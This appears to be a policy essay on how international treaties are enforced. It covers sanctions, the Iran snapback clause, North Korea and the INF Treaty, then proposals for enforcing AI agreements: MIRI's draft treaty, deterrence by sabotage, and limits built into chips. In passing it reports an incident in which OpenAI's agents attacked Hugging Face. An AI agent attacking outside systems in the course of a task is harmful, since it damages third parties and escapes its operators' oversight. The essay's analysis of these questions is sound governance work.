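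Some sanctions have the opposite problem of being too attractive to the governments that impose them. Domestic manufacturers usually welcome a tariff on foreign competitors, so a government may accuse another of a breach as an excuse to impose one. Trade treaties therefore normally require a ruling before a member retaliates. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, the accused government could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once in almost half a century. Under the WTO rules in force since 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

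The WTO's system has since partly broken down. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and the appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can now prevent a final ruling by appealing to that body, unless it has agreed to another form of appeal. Making punishment automatic was therefore not enough, because a powerful member could still disable the appeals body that punishment depended on.

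### Help or punishment?

Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how much punishment treaties need. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think governments are generally inclined to keep their agreements. They give three reasons:

- Officials have limited time, so they follow an existing rule instead of recalculating its costs and benefits every week.
- Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they negotiate the terms to suit their interests.
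- Most officials feel obliged to obey the law, so a colleague who proposes breaking a treaty has to overcome that presumption.

Chayes and Chayes treat this inclination to comply as a useful assumption because they think nobody can measure compliance in general. They ask, for example, how a researcher should weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

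Chayes and Chayes argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or administrative capacity to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. Threats do little to solve these problems. They also regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. Scholars who share their view recommend clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each member is doing.

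Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments usually comply with treaties but deny that this makes punishment unimportant. In their analogy, a school official whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75% finds that its orchestras make about as few mistakes in concert as those in a rival district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments could likewise have good compliance records because they sign treaties that require little of them.

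Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes governments act very differently than they would without it. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement, and each values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a 5% cut, each side only needs to threaten to answer a breach with two periods of high tariffs. Even if both threaten never to cooperate again, they can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

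Much of the arms control record fits this argument. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited the number of missile launchers and bombers, but according to Downs and colleagues, it let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, much as they had already planned. As trade agreements became steadily more demanding, governments also strengthened the penalties for breaking them, as they did at the WTO.

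Downs and colleagues have more mixed evidence from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers limited the size of their warships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20%, and neither ambiguity nor incapacity explains that. But Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than announced, and Japan didn't begin building it until 1937, after its treaty obligations had ended. They also count two American aircraft carriers that were about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit. The United States justified the excess with a disputed clause that allowed extra protection on existing ships, so ambiguity did play a part there.

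A Soviet radar shows how a disputed breach can grow into a clear one. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. Chayes and Chayes write that the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably too far, and the United States did not react. Some observers think this encouraged the Soviet Union to build another at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that this radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. By then the United States had made clear that it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood, a sanction that the 1972 treaty did not provide for.

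The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because each describes a different kind of breach. If a government gains almost nothing by breaking a rule, help or a clearer text will probably be enough to make it comply. But those remedies don't work for every small breach. Europe's 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution had a clear text and gave its members enough time, yet governments with more capacity did not comply better. If a government gains a great deal from a breach, Downs and colleagues are right that it must also expect a heavy loss. An AI treaty that required only tests that developers already run would need little enforcement, but one that stopped a government from building a model it expected to give it a decisive lead would be extremely deep and would need heavy penalties.

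### The 2022 review of treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to settle such questions with data. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. The combined analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with one of the researchers.

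Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea or security. In those five fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice linked with better results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body as examples of these mechanisms. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

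This supports Downs and colleagues, and it counts against the hope that openness alone will keep governments honest. But two other results suggest that penalties don't explain everything. Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism, Nautilus reports. One likely reason is that a country can raise its own tariffs against a cheat even if the treaty has no clause providing for it. Researchers also found the largest effects when they looked at the time of signing, much smaller effects after ratification, and no detectable effects after a treaty took legal force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. If legal penalties were the main cause, one would expect the effects to appear after the penalties became available.

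The review can't prove that adding a penalty improves a treaty. Governments that accept penalties may be the ones that already meant to comply, the same selection problem that Downs and colleagues found in the compliance record. A finding of no significant effect can also mean that researchers had too few studies to detect one. The review covered only treaties with more than two members, so it provides little evidence about agreements between two rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union. A study that sorts treaties by their clauses would also miss punishment that countries expect but that isn't written into the treaty. The political scientist Dai notes that the United States and the Soviet Union expected punishment for a dramatic breach of some arms control agreements that contained no formal enforcement provisions.

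### How often economic sanctions work

The best-known count of economic sanctions is in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues. They studied cases that began between 1914 and 2000 and scored each from 1 to 4 on both how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

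| What the sanctions were for | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| A change of regime or more democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| All goals | 204 | 70 | 34% |

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 cases, out of 115, that the second edition counted as successes, and accepted only five. He thought force had decided 18 of the others, and in eight he found no sign that the target had made the concession. He classed six as trade disputes rather than attempts to change a country's political behaviour, and considered three impossible to judge. His success rate is about 4% (five of 115).

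Much of the gap comes from what each counted as a success. Hufbauer and colleagues count a case if sanctions contributed substantially, even alongside military action. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can replace force, so he didn't count successes that force had produced. Both numbers are relevant to a government choosing how to enforce an AI treaty. Sanctions may be a useful part of a response, but they would seldom make a determined state give up something it considers vital.

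Both counts also focus mainly on sanctions that governments imposed. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset includes threats that were never carried out. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi expanded it in 2014 to 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, many of them about trade. The success rate in TIES is roughly a third if success requires the target to give in at least partly, and around half if negotiated settlements also count.

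Studies that leave out threats can underestimate how well sanctions work, because when a threat succeeds, no sanctions are imposed. Suppose 100 governments want to break a rule and the threat of sanctions stops 80 of them. The other 20 break it, and sanctions make two of them reverse course. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 10%, although the policy prevented or reversed 82 of the 100 potential breaches.

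Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that the threat of US sanctions deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that required the United States to cut off aid to countries that acquired certain nuclear technology, and the government began to impose such sanctions regularly. Miller compared countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and found that, after this change, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or security were much less likely to start a weapons programme. The states that still started one were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped their programmes once under way.

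In those years, more countries also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), suppliers tightened their export rules, and some American allies came to feel safer without a bomb. Miller's statistics can't separate the effects of all these changes from the effect of threatened sanctions. But his detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan make the sanctions explanation more convincing, since American pressure played a large part in ending both countries' programmes.

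A government has good reason to discount such a threat if it expects the enforcing state to need its help later. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over the country's nuclear programme, but restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It cut off aid again in 1990, after those forces had left. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### The Montreal Protocol: trading only with members

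The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosols. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it cuts its own CFCs. A country that stayed outside the treaty could avoid the cost of switching to substitutes. It could also attract factories from member countries and sell those countries the CFCs they were giving up.

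The treaty removes much of this gain by banning trade in the listed chemicals between members and non-members. Hathaway and Shapiro explain that the ban makes membership more attractive and creates a benefit that the other members can take away from a violator by suspending its trading rights. Each additional member strengthens the threat, because an outsider has fewer places to buy and sell.

The enforcers' dilemma is mild here because a country that bans CFC imports loses little. It is phasing out CFCs anyway, and its chemical companies gain customers for the substitutes. Banning imports of oil or grain would hurt it much more. Customs officers could also apply the ban to countries outside the treaty without waiting for a court to decide who had done wrong.

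Every UN member has joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 98% of the chemicals it covers. It is hard to say how much of this the trade ban achieved. Downs and colleagues thought the original treaty was shallow, citing research that found polluters had been prepared to make the cuts voluntarily. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, but amendments soon deepened the treaty by requiring them to stop almost completely. By then, substitutes were cheaper and a fund was paying developing countries' costs, so the trade ban was not the only incentive to comply.

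Members of the Montreal Protocol have preferred helping countries comply to punishing them. In 1995, Russia said it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted where it could export the chemicals, and several of them then paid to close Russia's CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. This is close to what Chayes and Chayes recommend, though Russia knew that its trading rights were at stake.

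A later breach was secret. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The banned chemical was cheaper for making insulating foam, so illegal producers stood to profit. China tightened its policing and emissions fell back, without any suspension of its trading rights. The Chinese government had little reason to protect these producers, and the gas was detectable in the air far beyond China's borders. A government might protect a secret AI project that it ran itself, and other countries might not be able to detect it.

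### Iran: sanctions that return unless someone stops them

In July 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one weapon. Iran could have gained by breaking the deal, because more enriched uranium would have brought it closer to a bomb and strengthened its position in later talks.

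The drafters knew that Russia or China might veto new UN sanctions after a breach, so they included a "snapback" clause that could restore the old sanctions automatically. Any participant other than Iran could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. A permanent member that accused Iran of a breach could therefore bring the sanctions back alone, and Russia or China could not use a veto to stop it.

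The United States withdrew from the deal first, in May 2018, and reimposed its sanctions even though IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The snapback applied only to Iran, so nobody could use it against the United States. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons. In August 2020, the United States tried to trigger the snapback, but nearly all the other Council members refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the deal.

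Britain, France and Germany still had the right to use the clause, but they waited about six years after Iran's first open breach. Using it would have ended what remained of the deal, and they hoped to negotiate instead. They had to decide by 18 October 2025, when the clause was due to expire. By then, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had restricted the inspectors' access. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attacks.

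The three governments triggered the snapback on 28 August. They offered to delay it if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran's response did not satisfy them. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, Russia and China tried to delay the sanctions by another six months but failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

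The voting rule therefore worked as its drafters intended, but the sanctions were much less effective as a deterrent. Iran had already lost most of the deal's economic benefits when the United States restored its own sanctions, so the UN measures threatened only a fairly small additional loss. A clause that prevents states from blocking a penalty also can't make them carry it out. Russia and China declared the snapback legally void and said they would not recognise the restored sanctions.

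The snapback also had to restore every UN sanction at once, so the three European governments had no suitable response to Iran's first small breaches. If the deal had let them restore sanctions one at a time, they might have acted in 2019, when Iran was only slightly over the limits.

### North Korea: little left to take away

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s, inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. In June 1994, the IAEA withdrew its technical assistance, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

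A reward slowed the programme for a while. In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactors in return for fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making weapons. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

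The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. When North Korea announced its withdrawal, it said it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest of the period in 1993. The other members have never formally agreed on whether it is still a party. This uncertainty made little practical difference, since the inspectors had already left. If the withdrawal was lawful, North Korea was free to pursue openly the nuclear weapons work it had been accused of doing in secret.

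North Korea's government had a great deal to gain from a nuclear bomb, which might protect it from invasion. The country was poor and isolated, and the United States had recently named it as part of an "axis of evil" along with Iraq, which an American-led coalition invaded in March 2003. The Security Council could have punished North Korea immediately, but China, which supplied much of its food and fuel, opposed sanctions and feared that a collapse would send refugees across the border. The Council imposed its first sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

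Hathaway and Shapiro note that outcasting has little power over a state with few cooperative benefits left to lose. Their example is Burma, and North Korea is another. It still had vital economic ties with China, and when China supported much tougher sanctions in 2017, North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80% the following year. North Korea still did not disarm. By then it had tested six nuclear bombs, and giving them up would have meant trusting the countries it had built them to deter. The same loss of trade might have had more effect in 2003, before the weapons existed.

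Enforcement has weakened since. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. By then North Korea was supplying ammunition for Russia's war in Ukraine, so it had become useful to a state that was supposed to enforce the rules against it, much as Pakistan had in 1981.

### The INF Treaty: a punishment that also freed the violator

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and the treaty's inspections ended in 2001.

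In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and later said the missile, the 9M729, could fly only 480 kilometres. It also made accusations against the United States, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. There were no inspections and no court to decide, so each government judged the evidence for itself. The other NATO members eventually agreed that Russia was in breach.

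If the accusation was right, Russia gained a missile that it could move by road and hide more easily than a ship or an airfield. Russia could use it to threaten targets across Europe and to counter countries such as China, which had many missiles in this range and had never signed the treaty. The gain was limited, since Russia could already reach the same targets with missiles fired from ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed.

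The United States was the main party able to punish Russia. It first tried diplomacy, and in 2017 it added sanctions on two Russian companies and began research on its own missile. None of this made Russia give up the 9M729. In February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

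This was a clear case of reciprocity, and it shows a weakness of relying on reciprocity alone. Once the United States left, Russia no longer had to hide or deny its missile. Withdrawal could deter Russia only if Russia feared new American missiles more than it valued its own, and in 2019 the United States had none ready and no European country had agreed to host them. In the repeated game described earlier, a violator loses because both sides return to a contest that harms them both, but that loss is smaller if the violator expects to do well in the contest.

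The United States had another motive for leaving. American commanders had complained for years that the treaty stopped them from matching China's land-based missiles in Asia. Hathaway and Shapiro's warning about punishments that are too attractive also applies here. Russia's alleged breach may have been the reason for the withdrawal, or a justification for something the United States increasingly wanted to do. Both could be true, and Russian compliance would not have removed the American motive to match China's missiles.

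## Enforcement proposals for AI agreements between states

States have not yet agreed on a limit for AI like the one in the INF Treaty, which Russia and the United States could accuse each other of breaking. The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed on a penalty for staying silent. Researchers have proposed much stricter agreements, with penalties that range from cutting off the violator's chip supply to air strikes.

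### What the United States and China have agreed

On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that week, and their governments then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

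Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the incident would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The US government couldn't have given a prompt warning, because OpenAI took ten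 days to link the attack to its own agents.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not take major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

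*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz, adds that China's account of the meeting includes a promise to keep AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. Because the understanding is so vague, the two governments would find it hard to agree that either had broken it.

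CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump also told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules and would work on them together. The two remarks are compatible if he would accept a deal with China but not an international body with power over American companies. A treaty with foreign inspectors would probably need such a body.

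Before the trip, Bessent said he hoped the two countries would exchange standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

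### Three proposals and four questions

The proposals for stricter agreements mainly concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty that would halt progress towards it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, expect rivals to deter each other by threatening sabotage. Other researchers want to build the limits into AI chips.

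| | MIRI's draft treaty | Mutual sabotage | Limits built into chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others see a breach in time? | Large training runs, probably; secret research, perhaps not | Only with good spying | Often unnecessary, if the chip blocks the breach |
| Is the response credible? | Yes against most states | Covert sabotage is; bombing is less so | Yes, where the chip acts by itself |
| Could it start a war? | Yes, at the last step | Yes | Less likely, but a shutdown could look like an attack |
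| Does it work against the United States and China? | Each can block a ruling against itself | Each can hurt the other, but both have nuclear weapons | Only if each gives the other some control over its chips |

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, each member would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility.

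A dispute could then go through five steps:

1. A member that suspects a breach notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge this and five days to explain itself.
2. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can order an inspection of a suspected site. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions.
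4. Members can restrict trade, assets and visas, and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, members can sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force.

A state that attacks under the fifth step must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it can't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. A state that leaves the treaty must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. Even after it leaves, the other members can attack any attempt it makes to build superintelligence.

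Enforcement could work against a small state, because the United States and China could cut off its chips together and it would have little power to retaliate. Scher and colleagues think the two would also need to act against other countries, because a US–Chinese halt without global enforcement might last only a couple of years before a third country caught up.

The procedure is much weaker against the United States or China. The council can act only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that one of its companies had broken the rules. To get around this, the draft lets any member with credible evidence take the fifth step without the council's approval. Enforcement against one superpower would then depend on whether the other was willing to attack it. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker could block a ruling against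 itself.

Many treaties leave the use of force implicit. Scher and colleagues make it explicit because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written rule can limit its misuse. The second reason is reasonable, since other governments would have a standard for judging an attack. But their draft also assumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A government looking for an excuse to bomb a rival's data centres could cite one training run slightly over the limit, although it would still have to argue that bombing was necessary and proportionate.

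Another objection is that a state that kept its chips could break the treaty and train a dangerous model before anyone could stop it. Scher and colleagues concede that destroying the chips and the factories might give the world a decade's warning. But they would rather keep today's AI in use, and they are optimistic that good verification and political will would be enough. Some critics also fear that a body tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that on the present course perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

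They accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such a treaty, so they also describe how it might grow in stages. The early stages include joint declarations, secure communication channels and confidential yearly reports on the most dangerous systems. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the proposed communication channels. The yearly reports would be a bigger step, because each government would have to reveal something about systems that the other hadn't already detected.

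### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government has less reason to start building superintelligence if it expects other governments to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that no government can safely let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Other governments might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then attack its power supply or cooling systems, and finally bomb its data centres.

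The threat of sabotage can deter states without a treaty, and the authors think the great powers already face it. The authors doubt that a moratorium could hold without a threat of force, because armies want many of the capabilities it would ban. The threat of sabotage could also support a treaty, and MIRI's fifth step relies on it.

This deters only if a rival notices the project in time. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better training method. The proposal's main concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and improve very quickly. That process may have no obvious starting point. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan said it had already begun, according to the Turkish site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. If he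 is right, a government still waiting for a clear signal to act has missed the start.

The threat is also more credible for small attacks than for large ones. Suppose a rival's success would do a government 100 units of harm, and a war would do it 200. An air strike has a 60% chance of stopping the project and a 20% chance of starting a war. The expected harm from war is 40, so the strike is worthwhile only if the government thinks the project is more than two-thirds likely to succeed. A covert cyberattack with a 30% chance of stopping the project and a 2% chance of starting a war would be worthwhile once the project's chance of success passed 13%. With these invented numbers, a government would sabotage the project early but bomb it only late, when the rival might already have copied the model to other sites.

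Covert sabotage is hard to use as a deterrent because a government that reveals how it could break into a data centre gives the owner a chance to fix the vulnerability, but if it reveals nothing, the owner may not believe it can do any damage. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberattack reportedly by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran kept enriching uranium, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites.

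Unlike Iran, China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so an attack on either's data centres could lead to a catastrophe much like the one it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest reducing this risk by stating in advance which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities and using AI to help with inspections. These measures would help, but they all need some cooperation between the rivals.

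Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after an attack, which is easy to recognise. With AI, it would have to attack first, based on a guess about what a rival was about to build. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Their case depends partly on the alternatives being worse, which may be right if no treaty is available. But that is a reason to add inspections to make the threat less dangerous, rather than to rely on the threat alone.

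### Limits built into the chips

Proposals for hardware-enabled guarantees would build much of the enforcement into AI chips. One design, which Aarne and Petrie's study of international agreements builds on, gives each chip a second, secure processor that checks what the chip is doing, and a sealed case that disables the chip if someone tries to open it. The secure processor could stop the chip from joining a training run above an agreed size. New rules would take effect only if the governments in the agreement approved them.

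This avoids much of the enforcer's usual problem, because no government has to give up trade or risk a war to stop the breach. Scher and colleagues describe two stronger versions. The United States and China could put switches in each other's data centres that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, chips could need a licence that expired unless several governments renewed it. The licence is the better deterrent because the penalty takes effect unless someone acts to prevent it. The drafters of the Iran deal chose a snapback clause for the same reason.

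A government that can switch off another country's AI chips could use that power for purposes other than enforcing the agreement. If the United States and China came close to war over Taiwan, each would be tempted to shut down the other's AI and would fear that the other would do it first. By then hospitals and banks might depend on those chips. Anyone who stole the right cryptographic keys could do the same damage. Chips that only enforced a fixed limit would be safer than chips with an off switch, because they would keep running permitted work during unrelated disputes.

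Incomplete coverage is also a problem, because a system that covers 95% of chips could still fail completely unless inspectors found the rest. In a country with a million chips as powerful as the H100, the 50,000 without the device could together reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours, under the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use.

The technology isn't ready yet. A 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that developing chips that could resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years, though less secure versions might take only months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. They think engineers could add the technology to existing chips within another one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

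Even a perfect device would need the consent of both superpowers. China would have to use approved chips rather than design its own without the device, and the United States would have to let Chinese officials help decide what American data centres could run. A president who rejects "globalist regulation" seems unlikely to agree.

### Who controls the supply of chips

All three proposals are easier to carry out while few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory. Scher and colleagues consider this supply chain fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret.

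The United States has more control over the chip supply than other countries because the companies involved are based there or in places friendly to it. It can deny chips to China and, with its partners, to almost any small state. No country can do the same to the United States unless Taiwan or the Netherlands turns against it. The draft treaty would require the council to approve sales of chipmaking equipment between members, so China could block ASML's deliveries to an American factory. That would make the leverage mutual, but the United States would have to agree to give up its advantage.

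Cutting off chips is also a slow penalty. A violator keeps the chips it already has, which last for a few years, and it might finish a dangerous model before it ran short. The penalty could also lead to war. In August 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. A government completely cut off from chips might think it had to act before it fell too far behind, perhaps by seizing the chip factories in Taiwan.

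### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met. It closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips.

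China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if the United States pressed ahead. China has retaliated before. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month China introduced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments then suspended these measures under a truce that now runs until 10 January 2027. China had no comparable chips to withhold, so it restricted a different product that American industry needed. The United States would have to expect a similar response if it cut off chips to punish a breach of an AI treaty.

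*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily (中国日报), accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. Bessent sees no conflict between keeping humans in charge of military decisions and competing for the lead in AI, and governments can do both, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. But the chip dispute affects whether Chinese officials trust American proposals. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She added that China doesn't know whom to deal with in Washington, where Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had clashed over chip restrictions.

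China's efforts to make its own chips weaken this leverage. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, because China is building its own supply. He believes China is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne, though he has an interest in saying so because he is defending the controls. If he is right, the threat of cutting off chips may still deter China for years, but each new Chinese chip factory weakens it. A self-sufficient China would lose much less by breaking a treaty it had signed while it still needed foreign chips.

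More efficient training has a similar effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, which the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could do that in about a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, though Scher and colleagues dislike this measure. Without this restriction, governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers.

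### Why export controls are not treaty penalties

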